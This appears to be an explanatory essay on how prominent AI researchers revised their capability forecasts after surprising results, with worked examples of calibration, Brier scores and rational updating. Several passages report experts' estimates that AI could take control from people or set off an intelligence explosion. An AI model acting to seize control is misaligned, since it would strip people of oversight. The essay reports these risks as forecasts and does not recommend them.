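# How leading AI researchers revised their capability predictions after surprising results

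## What a capability forecast is and how a revision can be judged

A capability forecast is a statement about when an AI system will be able to do a stated thing, or how probable it is that one will by a given date. Researchers have made such forecasts almost since the field began. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of its founders, expected machines to do any work a man can do within twenty years, as the wiki page *Timeline of AI timelines* records. The modern record starts in 2012, when deep learning (training neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data) began to displace older methods. Since then deep-learning systems have several times done things that prominent researchers expected much later, and many of those researchers changed their forecasts in public. A change in a forecaster's stated probability or date is a revision. These are the results behind most of the well-known ones:

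| Date | Result | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet | A neural network won the ImageNet image-recognition contest with about 15% errors, against 26% for the runner-up |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo | Google DeepMind's program beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI's language model did new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, with no further training |
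| June 2022 | Minerva | Google's language model solved about half of MATH, a benchmark (fixed set of test problems) of school competition mathematics |
| November 2022 to March 2023 | ChatGPT and GPT-4 | ChatGPT held fluent conversations on almost any subject; GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam |
| 2024 to 2025 | Reasoning models | Models such as OpenAI's o1 worked through long chains of steps before answering, and improved sharply at mathematics and programming |
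| July 2025 | Olympiad gold | Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems |
| May to November 2026 | Research mathematics | AI systems settled famous open problems, including the Riemann hypothesis |

The results of 2026 came within six months of one another. In May an OpenAI model resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes as the first somewhat famous problem solved by a language model. On 8 September OpenAI released *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), which proves that the equations of fluid motion can develop a singularity in finite time. The question was one of the Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each. OpenAI released 706 further results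 in October. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with the company's model Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and bears on how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Williams reports that independent mathematicians had confirmed it with several checking programs by the next day.

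### The parts of a forecast

A forecast that other people can check has an event, a date, a probability and a resolution, which is a set of criteria fixed beforehand for judging whether it came true. Many famous predictions lack most of these. In 2016 Bill Gates said that human-level AI would take "at least 5 times as long as what Ray Kurzweil says", referring to an inventor known for predicting early dates. Nobody can score this prediction because it gives no year or probability, and people disagree about what "human-level" means. *Timeline of AI timelines* also lists a much better example from 2021. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave "transformative AI" (roughly, AI that can automate scientific and technological research) more than a 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100.

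Karnofsky's numbers are points on a timeline, which is a forecaster's probability distribution over the date when a stated level of AI arrives. The median is the date by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance that it will have arrived, in his case about 2060. Public argument tends to quote only the median. But two people with a median of 2060 can give very different probabilities of arrival by 2036, and those probabilities matter more to anyone planning for the next decade.

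The same facts can resolve a forecasting question as true or false, depending on what the question counts as evidence. In the autumn of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, how likely it was that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. Williams reports that they gave 10%. The event, date and probability are clear, but the criterion for a solution is not. Several programs have checked a proof, but the Clay Institute requires publication and then a two-year wait before it considers a prize. The question resolves as true in 2026 if a checked proof is enough, and as false if the Clay Institute's requirements must be met first.

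### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 70% of the events given a 70% chance should happen. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, not a single one. Someone who gives a 10% chance to an event that then happens may still be perfectly calibrated, because about one in ten such events should happen.

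Nor does calibration make a forecaster useful. Suppose a fifth of all the milestones on some list arrive on time. A forecaster who answers "20%" to every question will be calibrated, and will give no help at all in telling which milestones to expect. The Brier score covers both failings. It is the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. An invented example with three forecasts:

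| Forecast for the coming year | Probability | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system passes a certain exam | 0.8 | 1 | 0.04 |
| An AI system beats the best players of a certain game | 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 |
| An AI system proves a certain conjecture | 0.1 | 1 | 0.81 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.94, so the Brier score is about 0.31. Answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25. This forecaster was on the right side of 50% two times out of three and still did worse than that, because a confident miss adds so much to the score. If she had said 40% on the conjecture, still on the wrong side, her score would have been about 0.16.

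The error is squared so that a forecaster cannot improve her expected score by reporting a more cautious or more dramatic probability than the one she believes. If she believes that an event has probability *p* but reports *q*, her expected score on that question is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which is smallest when *q* equals *p*.

### What a rational revision looks like

Scores have to wait for outcomes, and the forecasts about AI that people care about most have no outcome yet. That leaves the revisions themselves, and for these probability theory supplies a firm rule: today's probability must equal the average of the probabilities that the forecaster expects to hold later, with each weighted by its chance. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, gave the rule its popular name. Statisticians had it earlier; Bayesian Spectacles' *Geometric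 Intuition for a Surprising Result* cites a 1983 paper by Goldstein. For an event H and a piece of evidence E that may or may not turn up:

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

Say a forecaster gives 20% to the event that an AI system will do some hard task by the end of 2030. Next month a laboratory will publish a test. She thinks there is a 30% chance of a striking result, and she knows that a striking result would raise her to 45%. What should she say if it does not appear? The rule fixes the answer:

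0.20 = 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × *x*, so *x* = 0.065 / 0.70 ≈ 0.09

Her probability must fall to about 9%. If it would stay at 20% instead, her expected later probability is 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.20, or 27.5%, and she should forecast that now.

Suppose the striking result does appear, and she raises her probability from 20% to 45% overnight. She made no error, because she had already given this result a 30% chance, though a journalist might well describe her as an expert caught out by events. A single revision, however large, is not evidence of a bad forecast unless we know how likely she had thought the result was beforehand.

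The rule requires only that the average of a forecaster's possible future forecasts equal the current one. People often take it to mean that nobody should be able to predict which way their own forecast will move, but the forecaster above had a 70% chance of moving down. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a starker example in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). Someone who is 99% sure who won an election should also be 99% sure that opening the newspaper will make them more confident. The 1% chance of falling to zero balances the 99% chance of gaining one percentage point.

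A forecaster's present probability should equal the average of the probabilities she expects to hold later, which limits how likely she can think a large increase is. Carlsmith writes that she should never see more than a 1-in-*x* chance that her probability will later grow *x*-fold. (If she had a chance *c* of ending at *x* times her present probability *p*, her average would be at least *cxp*, and that cannot exceed *p*.) So a person at 1% should think it at most 10% likely that she will ever be at 10%. Carlsmith checked his own forecast in a similar way. He had published a 5% probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 and a 65% probability that sufficiently advanced AI systems would exist by then. Together these implied that if he saw such systems, he would expect to be about 92% confident that no catastrophe would follow. He did not believe he would feel that confident, so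 he concluded, without any new evidence, that the 5% had been too low.

A long run of revisions in one direction is harder to interpret. Yudkowsky has publicly complained of watching others "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions", which he took as a mark of poor reasoning. Such a run can suggest under-reaction, which means revising too little on new evidence, so that later revisions tend to go the same way. Lewis (2023) disputes this inference in *Rational predictions often update predictably*. Someone who gives Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of re-election should expect most of the coming signs to favour him. A good sign might raise her forecast to 63% and a bad one might lower it to 54%, so if good signs are twice as likely as bad ones, her expected forecast stays at 60%. Most such forecasters will then see their forecasts rise gradually, even though they never under-react.

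Lewis is right about favourites, but his argument is a much weaker defence of a climb that starts from a low probability, which is the usual pattern in AI. Suppose a forecaster goes from 5% to 10%, 20%, 40% and finally 80%. Each doubling had a chance of at most one in two, and the whole climb had a chance of at most one in sixteen, if she was reasoning well at the start. One such climb could be bad luck, but the same climb on ten unrelated questions would be close to proof that her starting probabilities were too low or her steps too small. Lewis accepts that a track record over many questions can show that a forecaster updates too slowly, for instance if her later probabilities on each question are more underconfident than her first ones.

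There is no strong reason to assume in advance that forecasters under-react. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, the economists Augenblick and Rabin (2019) built a statistical test on the rule and found that forecasters of world events moved their forecasts about 20% too much. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people in experiments and markets over-reacted to weak signals and under-reacted to strong ones, so the direction of the error may depend on the strength of the evidence.

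Forecasters who saw the same surprise do not meet the condition of "unrelated questions". If fifty researchers bring their dates forward in the months after ChatGPT, their revisions are closer to one observation than to fifty. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the essayist Scott Alexander quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, explaining that a splashy event makes people reopen their forecasts and talk to one another, so even revisions that come from fresh thinking cluster around the event. A researcher who moves a little each time a respected colleague announces a change may also be counting one piece of evidence several times. If so, her revisions would look just like under-reaction, but the right correction would be to move part of the way back.

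### Why a date can slide with no news

The rule applies to the probability of a fixed event, such as an AI system reaching a given capability by the end of 2030. Most public forecasts about AI give a date instead, and the rule does not apply to dates in the same way.

A forecaster should update as time passes without the predicted event, even if she learns nothing else. *Updating on the passage of time and conditional prediction curves* (2022), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a formula for an event that is equally likely to happen at any moment. If she starts with probability *p* that the event will *not* happen before the deadline, and a fraction *f* of the period passes without it, her new probability should be *p* to the power (1 − *f*). If she starts at 80% against, she should be at about 89% against halfway through without the event, which lowers her probability that it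 will happen from 20% to about 11%.

Ask the same forecaster for a median date and the picture changes. Suppose she thinks that a certain capability has a 5% chance of arriving in any year, provided it has not arrived already. The chance that it is still missing after *n* years is 0.95 to the power *n*, which reaches one half at *n* ≈ 13.5. As long as it stays missing and she learns nothing else, her forecasts run like this:

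| Start of year | Median date | Chance of arrival before 2041 |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | mid-2040 | 51% |
| 2032 | mid-2045 | 37% |
| 2037 | mid-2050 | 19% |

The forecaster's median date is always thirteen and a half years ahead. She has held one opinion throughout and applied it correctly, although to others she seems to keep postponing her prediction.

Her median also breaks the rule about averages. Over the first year, there is a 95% chance that it moves one year later and a 5% chance that the capability arrives and the date jumps some 13 years earlier. She should therefore expect her median to move about 0.3 years later on average. Her mean date, about nineteen and a half years ahead, does balance, because 0.95 × 1 equals 0.05 × 19. But even the mean is a poor basis for judging her, because Augenblick and Rabin prove that rational reasoning puts no limit on how far a series of expected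 values may swing, unless we also know how wide the forecaster's uncertainty was. Large repeated swings in a probability are suspicious because it must stay between 0 and 1, but a date has no such limits.

Platt's law, an old joke in the field that Alexander credits to Charles Platt, holds that all forecasts put transformative AI about 30 years from the day of the forecast. Forecasters who believed in a constant yearly chance of 2.3% could say "30 years" every time without contradicting themselves. Alexander compares surveys of AI researchers from 2016 and 2022 and finds that the predicted dates for a list of milestones slipped by a median of three years over those six years. He places this halfway between Platt's law and an ideal in which dates stay fixed unless there is news. That ideal is too strict, because a rational forecaster's dates should slip somewhat as time passes. How much they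 should slip depends on whether the forecaster thinks the yearly chance is rising. If it is, the median slips by less than a year per year, and few people who forecast AI would defend a constant chance given the growth in computing power and investment. A slip of three years in six could therefore reflect sound reasoning or habit, and we can't tell which from the dates alone.

A revision to an earlier date is easier to interpret than a revision to a later one. The passage of time without the predicted capability arriving can only push a forecaster's median date later. When the date moves earlier, as it did for many AI researchers after 2020, new information or new reasoning must have caused the change.

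### Which forecasts get into the record

The table of surprises includes only events that came sooner than prominent people expected, so it is a biased sample for judging forecasters. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives 10% to each of a hundred possible breakthroughs will see about ten of them happen. If ten do, a history of only those ten will show an expert who said "10%" ten times and seemed wrong each time, with a Brier score of 0.81. Her score over the full hundred is 0.09. The table leaves out breakthroughs that didn't happen, as well as forecasts that were too early, such as Simon's.

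The same bias makes anyone who always predicts "sooner" look more accurate than they are. Lewis describes ten questions on which a well-calibrated crowd says 90% and a brash forecaster says 99%. Nine of the events happen, and on those nine the crowd moves towards the brash forecaster. A list of only those nine would make him look like the better forecaster. Over all ten, though, his Brier score is about 0.098 and the crowd's is 0.090, where lower is better. (Lewis's figures are twice as large because he counts both possible outcomes of each question.)

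Counting public reversals is also a poor way to estimate what share of the field revised its views. A famous researcher who reverses a long-held view gives interviews about it, while a colleague who looked at the same results and saw no reason to change has nothing new to announce.

Some forecasts can't be scored. Some of these, like Gates's, are too vague, but many more were never written down and are known only from a researcher's later account of what he used to think. Such accounts are weaker evidence than a dated number. People who know how something turned out tend to remember having thought it more likely than they did, which would hide a surprise. Someone describing a change of mind is also tempted to overstate how confident the earlier view was, which would exaggerate the surprise.

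## Hinton and Bengio: two pioneers who moved their dates in 2023

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio helped invent deep learning, and in 2018 they shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Yann LeCun. In 2023 Hinton and Bengio both said publicly that machines might match or surpass human intelligence much sooner than they had believed.

### Hinton's forecasts

Hinton left Google in May 2023 to talk freely about the dangers of AI. He told the *New York Times* that he used to think machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away" but no longer thought so (AI Business, *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia*). In another interview from that time, he said he had "suddenly switched" his views and that AI systems were already very close to human intelligence.

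The pseudonymous Chinese essayist 立平坐看云起 (2026) recounts in *他从一个技术推动者转变为人类未来的警示者* that after leaving Google, Hinton also gave a range of 5 to 20 years. The range means little without a probability, because 50% confidence would leave an even chance of a date outside it, while 90% confidence would nearly rule out his earlier view.

In April 2025 Hinton told CBS that superintelligence (AI much more intelligent than people) could arrive in 4 to 19 years, with "a good chance" of 10 years or less. The trade site PPC Land described this as a significant acceleration. Hinton said that AI had developed faster than he expected, and cited agents, which can act in the world as well as answer questions, and the "chain-of-thought" used by newer reasoning models.

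His next forecast was about a narrower ability, mathematics. At a conference in New York in late May 2026, he predicted that AI would surpass the world's best mathematicians within a decade. He thought AI on Einstein's level might take about 20 years, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings*. He expected mathematics to come sooner because it is a closed system, where an AI can make its own conjectures, test them and learn from the failures. AlphaGo had improved in the same way once it stopped imitating expert moves and began generating its own games. Hinton expected language models to do the same. A model can find errors in its beliefs without new data, by reasoning from some of them to a conclusion that contradicts another.

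Within six months AI systems had settled the Navier–Stokes problem and proved the Riemann hypothesis. Results this early are consistent with "within a decade", but anyone who had planned for the middle of that decade would have been badly unprepared. The forecast has already come true if "outstrip" means proving what the best mathematicians could not, but the case is less clear if it means doing everything they do, including deciding which problems are worth the effort. Hinton described a similar division in a podcast that October, when he talked about giving GPT a 30-year-old idea of his for an algorithm. GPT designed and ran the experiments in minutes instead of the usual week, as 虎嗅网 reported in *“AI教父”辛顿最新警告* (2026), but choosing the problem and interpreting the result still depended on his decades of research.

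By then Hinton's warnings had become much more urgent. After briefing members of Congress in September, he said that estimates of the time until superintelligence had fallen from 30–50 years to 10 or 20, and that many researchers now expected it within a few years. He added that perhaps only one year remained to put safeguards in place, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı Hinton'dan yapay zeka uyarısı* (2026). In November he told Kennedy (2026), in *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*, that AI systems were close to developing their own successors without human help.

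Yet Hinton's own estimate had hardly changed. That same month he said he had been telling people that AI might overtake them within 10 years, until he heard the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano say it might happen within 18 months. Hinton called this frightening, Sanganee (2026) reports in *Nobelprisvindende professor advarer*.

Converting Hinton's statements to calendar years shows how little the later ones differ:

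| When he said it | Event | Forecast | Calendar years |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023, recalling his earlier view | AI smarter than people | 30 to 50 years or longer | After 2050 |
| After leaving Google | Human-level AI or beyond | 5 to 20 years | 2028 to 2043, if he said it in 2023 |
| April 2025 | Superintelligent AI | 4 to 19 years, "a good chance" of 10 or less | 2029 to 2044, with a good chance by 2035 |
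| May 2026 | AI better than the best mathematicians | Within a decade | By 2036 |
| November 2026 | AI smarter than people | Perhaps within 10 years | By 2036 |

Almost all of the movement came in 2023. The window he gave in 2025 is no earlier than the one before it, despite the talk of acceleration. He said "10 years" in both April 2025 and November 2026, which moved the implied date from 2035 to 2036. Repeating the figure would not have been a mistake if nothing relevant had happened in those nineteen months, but a great deal had. Most likely, "10 years" was a round figure that he repeated from talk to talk without recalculating. He may be revising it now. In *'Sock puppets'*, Field (2026) paraphrases him as telling a Toronto audience that superintelligence is closer than he ever believed.

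In his estimates of danger, by contrast, the percentage has stayed fairly steady while the event it refers to has changed. In April 2025 he gave a 10 to 20% chance that AI would eventually take control from people, and called the figure "just a wild guess". Lichtenberg reports the same 10 to 20% in June 2026, but for human extinction within 30 years. In October he told the BBC that a 10% risk of extinction within ten years was not an unreasonable estimate, according to Benčić (2026), in *Čuveni nobelovac*.

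### Why Hinton changed his mind

Hinton explained his reversal in 2023 with a comparison between brains and language models. Hamilton (2023), in *The 'godfather of AI' says he's scared tech will get smarter*, and AI Business both give its main steps:

1. The human brain has about 100 trillion connections between its neurons. The models behind ChatGPT have a trillion at most.
2. GPT-4 nevertheless knows hundreds of times more than any one person.
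3. The models therefore store far more knowledge in each connection, so their learning method may be better than the brain's.
4. Copies of a model can share what they have learned almost instantly, which people cannot do.

On these figures, each artificial connection holds well over ten thousand times as much knowledge as a connection in the brain. Researchers had long replied to claims like this that neural networks need enormous amounts of data to learn what a person picks up quickly. Hinton answered that people should be compared with a model that has already been trained. Such a model can learn a new task from a few examples, much as a professional physicist absorbs a new finding faster than a school student does.

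Very little of this was new in 2023. Hinton had known for decades roughly how many connections a brain has and that computers can copy a program exactly. GPT-3 could already learn tasks from a few examples in 2020. The new evidence was the amount of knowledge in GPT-4 and how well it could apply that knowledge, for instance to explain a joke or reason through several steps. This led Hinton to reinterpret the older facts. Language models had about a hundredth as many connections as a brain, and he now took this as a sign of efficiency rather than a handicap.

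The third step is the weakest. A language model trains on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so it might store more per connection because it has seen more, not because it learns better. The brain is in nearly the opposite situation, with a huge number of connections and comparatively little experience to train them on. A method that suits one may work poorly for the other. Hinton's point about few examples doesn't settle this, because it applies only after a model has already been trained on all that text.

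Hinton estimated a date by comparing the systems of 2023 with those of five years earlier and projecting the same difference forwards. His argument about learning methods doesn't provide a date, but it removes one reason to expect a long wait. If the brain's method is better, researchers may have to discover something like it first, and nobody can say how long that will take. If the existing method is better, most of the remaining work is to make the models larger, which companies were already doing.

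### Bengio's account

Bengio's own account, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (August 2023), is the more detailed of the two. He recalls that before ChatGPT, he thought human-level AI was plausible but "decades to centuries away". By August 2023, he expected it in 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence.

Bengio first reacted to ChatGPT by looking for its failures. He found some, and they seemed to confirm that the system was still far from "system 2" reasoning, psychologists' term for slow, deliberate thought. He had spent years trying to bring such reasoning into deep learning, and had argued in papers that existing systems lacked ingredients for it. Within a month or two of the release, though, he was more impressed by how rarely ChatGPT failed. It had largely mastered language, which he had not expected at all.

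GPT-4 then reasoned noticeably better. Bengio thought its designers had probably changed nothing fundamental and had only used more computing power, longer training, and more or better data. If so, the missing ingredients were not as necessary as he had argued. He had also been working for over two years on a new way to train large networks that might supply those ingredients. So he had two reasons to expect deliberate reasoning soon. Scale might be enough, and if it wasn't, he might already have part of the solution. The second reason should count for less with other people, since researchers tend to think well of their own methods.

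Bengio gave a probability for his range, which Hinton mostly did not, so the size of Bengio's revision is easier to judge. His 90% for 2028 to 2043 leaves at most a 10% chance that human-level AI arrives outside those years or never arrives. If in 2022 he would have given it a 20% chance of arriving by 2043, and his reasoning was sound, he should have thought it at most 22% likely that he would ever raise that chance to 90%. In that case, either something fairly unlikely happened within a year, or his earlier probability was too low given what he already knew.

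His own account supports the second explanation. In 2019 he read a draft of *Human Compatible*, a book on the dangers of AI by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. He says he followed its arguments but did not absorb what they meant for him and his career. He had built his identity around the idea that his work did good, and it is painful to consider that it might do great harm. He describes himself as "somehow looking the other way". A distant date made that easier, because a danger centuries away can be left to others. A researcher in that position therefore has some reason not to examine the date closely.

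In his 2025 talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio said that the reasoning models of 2024 had broken through barriers in reasoning, programming and abstraction, advances that he and others had thought were still many years away. This was the second time in about two years that progress in the field he knew best had been much faster than he expected. Two surprises are too few to prove that he under-reacted, but they suggest that even his "radically changed" estimate of 2023 had not moved far enough.

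By 2025 Bengio also had a different kind of evidence, from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. METR had measured time horizons, meaning the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, where length is the time the task takes a human expert. The best systems' time horizon had doubled every seven months over five years. Bengio said that if the trend continued, AI would reach human level in five years, or about 2030. At that pace, a one-hour horizon would grow to about 380 hours in five years, more than nine weeks of full-time work. He did not say why that length should count as human level, and he warned that the tasks came from one particular family. But he thought planning over long tasks was the largest remaining gap between AI and people, so a steady trend on that measure mattered more to him than another high exam score.

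Bengio's reasoning had become easier to check, because anyone can test a claim about a doubling time against the next year's models. In 2023 he had relied on his impressions of two chatbots and on his own research. His latest joint warning with Hinton, from September 2026, is less specific. They and scientists from OpenAI and Anthropic wrote that automating AI research could set off an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster, as Olson (2026) reported in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*.

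### Testimony as evidence

A survey would have recorded the change in Bengio's estimate, but not that he began by looking for failures or that GPT-4 undermined a claim in his own papers. Such details help readers judge whether a revision was reasonable and whether two revisions share a cause. Bengio credits Hinton with the argument that digital systems will pass human level soon after reaching it because they exchange knowledge so quickly, whereas speech, Bengio notes, carries about 39 bits a second. The two men's revisions are therefore not fully independent evidence.

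The evidence for what each man believed before he changed his mind is much less reliable than the evidence for his revised view. Both described their old views in 2023, after abandoning them, and neither attached a probability to them. Bengio's earlier estimate of "decades to centuries" could include 20 years, which is also the upper end of his new range, so the exact size of his revision is unknown. Hinton's memory of having thought superhuman AI was "way off" is probably sincere, but he was not cautious about everything. In 2016, he predicted that AI would outperform radiologists within about five years.

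The predicted events are also loosely defined. Hinton has given dates for machines smarter than people, for superintelligence and for AI better than the best mathematicians, and these could arrive years apart. His old figure of 30 to 50 years was for AI smarter than people, while his 2025 figure of 4 to 19 years was for superintelligence, which should be harder. If he meant the terms literally, he revised his forecast by even more than the difference between these figures, though he may have used the terms loosely.

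Press reports have added further errors. The BBC reported in a headline that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work. He says he never told anyone this, and he wrote his essay partly to correct it. In November 2026, Sanganee's article appeared under a headline about a Nobel-winning professor warning that AI would kill us in three years. The three-year figure came from Christiano, who had spoken of a "high risk of an AI takeover" in that time, as Wells (2026) records in *Driverless*. Hinton's own figure was ten years for AI to overtake people in intelligence.

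Researchers' changing views about when human-level AI will arrive are also mixed with their changing views about its danger. In 2025 Bengio said that love for his children and grandchild had made him devote himself to reducing the risks. That is a good explanation of why he began to take the danger seriously, but it isn't evidence of when human-level AI will arrive. A researcher's view on one question need not determine their view on the other. LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with both men, agreed in 2023 that intelligent machines would transform society, but rejected the idea that they would dominate people merely because they were smarter.

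## Critics of deep learning: who revised, who held, and on what grounds

Hinton and Bengio changed their minds about methods they had helped to invent. Other well-known researchers had argued for years that those methods lacked something essential. Some of their claims were forecasts about performance, such as that no system of a certain kind would do a certain thing by a certain date. A single result can refute such a forecast. Other claims were about mechanism, or what happens inside the system, such as that language models do not understand what they write. A critic can still maintain this even if a language model proves a famous theorem.

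Critics usually argued that neural networks lacked some ingredient, such as understanding or a model of the physical world, and that no system could do a certain task without it. If a network then does the task, it has the ingredient after all or the task never required it. The result alone doesn't show which, so two critics can accept it and give up different beliefs.

### Hofstadter

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but it could do nothing except play chess. Hofstadter stopped believing that chess requires intelligence, but he still thought machines were nowhere near intelligent.

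Douglas Hofstadter could not dismiss language models for long, because they could discuss almost anything. In June 2022 he was still publishing absurd questions that GPT-3 answered with confident nonsense. Asked when the Golden Gate Bridge was moved across Egypt for the second time, it gave a date. A year later, in a podcast interview transcribed in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he said that his core beliefs about the world were collapsing. He had expected it to take hundreds of years for anything to come close to a human mind. Now part of him thought it would take 5 years, part of him thought 20, and part of him had no idea.

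Nobody can check that forecast, but Hofstadter also gave up a claim about how thinking works, which is rarer. He had long argued that a self arises from loops, in which a brain's activity feeds back into itself. Inside a language model, signals pass through the layers in only one direction. Hofstadter said he would never have thought such a network could produce deep thinking, and called himself naive for having ruled it out.

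Hofstadter may have conceded too much. Readers who discussed the interview pointed out that a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and takes its own output as input for the next. This forms a loop through the written text, though the readers disagreed about how much information it carries. If this loop counts, ChatGPT is compatible with his old theory.

Hofstadter's reversal was also earlier and more gradual than his published articles suggest. The interview's transcriber writes that he had been voicing such fears in private since at least 2014. Years earlier, a program that composed imitation Chopin had fooled an audience of music teachers, and Hofstadter later told a meeting at Google that it had terrified him. His articles remained dismissive throughout this period.

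Hofstadter held on to one criticism. The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth* (2023) quotes his statement that it is a deep mistake to treat systems with no experience outside text as perfectly reliable authorities. This is consistent with his fear that they will soon surpass people, since a very capable system can still invent facts.

### Chollet

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the ARC benchmark in 2019 to test whether a system can handle problems unlike any it has seen. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. People find most of the puzzles easy. Memorising old ones is little help, because each has its own rule. Language models did badly for years. GPT-3 scored 0%, and GPT-4o scored about 5%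 in 2024.

Chollet concluded that language models mostly retrieve and recombine patterns from their training data. In June 2024 he said that OpenAI had set back progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) by five to ten years by drawing the whole field into language models. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) reprinted the remark in October 2026, but it does not reliably show what Chollet has thought since 2024.

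In December 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on ARC within the benchmark's cost limit, and 87.5% with about 170 times as much compute. Chollet announced the result himself and called it a real breakthrough in adapting to new tasks. In 2025 he shortened his timeline for AGI from about ten years to about five. Few of the revisions in this history were as prompt or followed as directly from a test the forecaster had designed.

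Chollet was slower to give up his claim about mechanism. He suggested that o3 searched through many possible chains of reasoning, which would make it a different kind of system from the language models he had criticised. OpenAI researchers described it as a language model trained further by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. If that description is right, language models could do what Chollet had thought they couldn't. His claim would survive if o3 were a different kind of system, because the claim would never have applied to it.

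Chollet's foundation, ARC Prize, has since issued two harder versions:

| Version | Launched | Task | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | Grid puzzles | GPT-4o about 5% in 2024; o3 up to 87.5% in December 2024 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Harder grid puzzles | Best competition entry 24% in 2025 and 91% in 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Unfamiliar games with no stated rules or goal | GPT-6 Astra 62.7% or 99.9% in September 2026, depending on the set-up |

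The competition scores for ARC-AGI-2 come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for the model. In the standard set-up, the model could carry forward only the notes it saved. With software that also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves, it scored 99.9%. A forecast that no model would pass 90% on this benchmark in 2026 would therefore be true of the standard set-up and false of the other. Astra also needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels.

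### LeCun

Yann LeCun, the third Turing Award winner of 2018, made one of the most specific predictions of any critic. In a January 2022 podcast, he said that a model trained only on text, even "GPT-5000", would never learn that pushing a table also moves an object sitting on it. He believed that no text spells out this obvious fact. The first version of ChatGPT was trained only on text and could answer such questions, so either some texts do state the fact or a model can infer it from other text.

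LeCun also had a mathematical argument that language models must fail at long answers. Suppose each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer somewhere from which it can't become correct. If these errors are independent, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is:

P(correct) = (1 − *e*)ⁿ

With an error rate of one in a thousand per token, the formula gives an answer of 1,000 tokens about a 37% chance of being correct, and an answer of 10,000 tokens about a 1 in 22,000 chance. The formula implies that reasoning models should get worse the longer they work, but they improved by working longer. It fails because a model can detect a bad step and go back, so many errors don't make the final answer wrong.

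The argument is still partly right, because AI systems succeed less often on longer tasks. Under the formula, success falls to 50% at a length of about 0.69/*e*, so the doubling of the time horizon that METR found every seven months would correspond to a halving of the error rate *e* over the same period. LeCun was wrong to say that the problem could not be fixed without a major redesign.

His dates moved much closer to those of the people he disagreed with. In October 2024 he said human-level AI would take several years, if not a decade, and pointed out that this matched the "several thousand days" of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, though he added that it could take much longer. But he expected a different kind of machine, one that learns to predict the physical world from video and other sensory data. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company that builds such systems, and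 in early 2026 he still held that language models cannot truly reason or plan because they lack a model of the world. His company stands to gain if he is right, so outsiders have some reason to discount his confidence.

ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra, when given an unfamiliar game, wrote down the game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state of play and planning moves. That is a world model, though a very simple one, and it is some evidence against LeCun's view. LeCun could reply that an abstract game is far easier to model than a physical setting such as a kitchen, which ARC-AGI-3 does not test.

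### Marcus

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, has long argued that neural networks need to be combined with symbolic systems, which follow explicit rules. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025), he wrote that pure scaling, meaning larger models and more data, had failed to produce AGI after about half a trillion dollars of investment.

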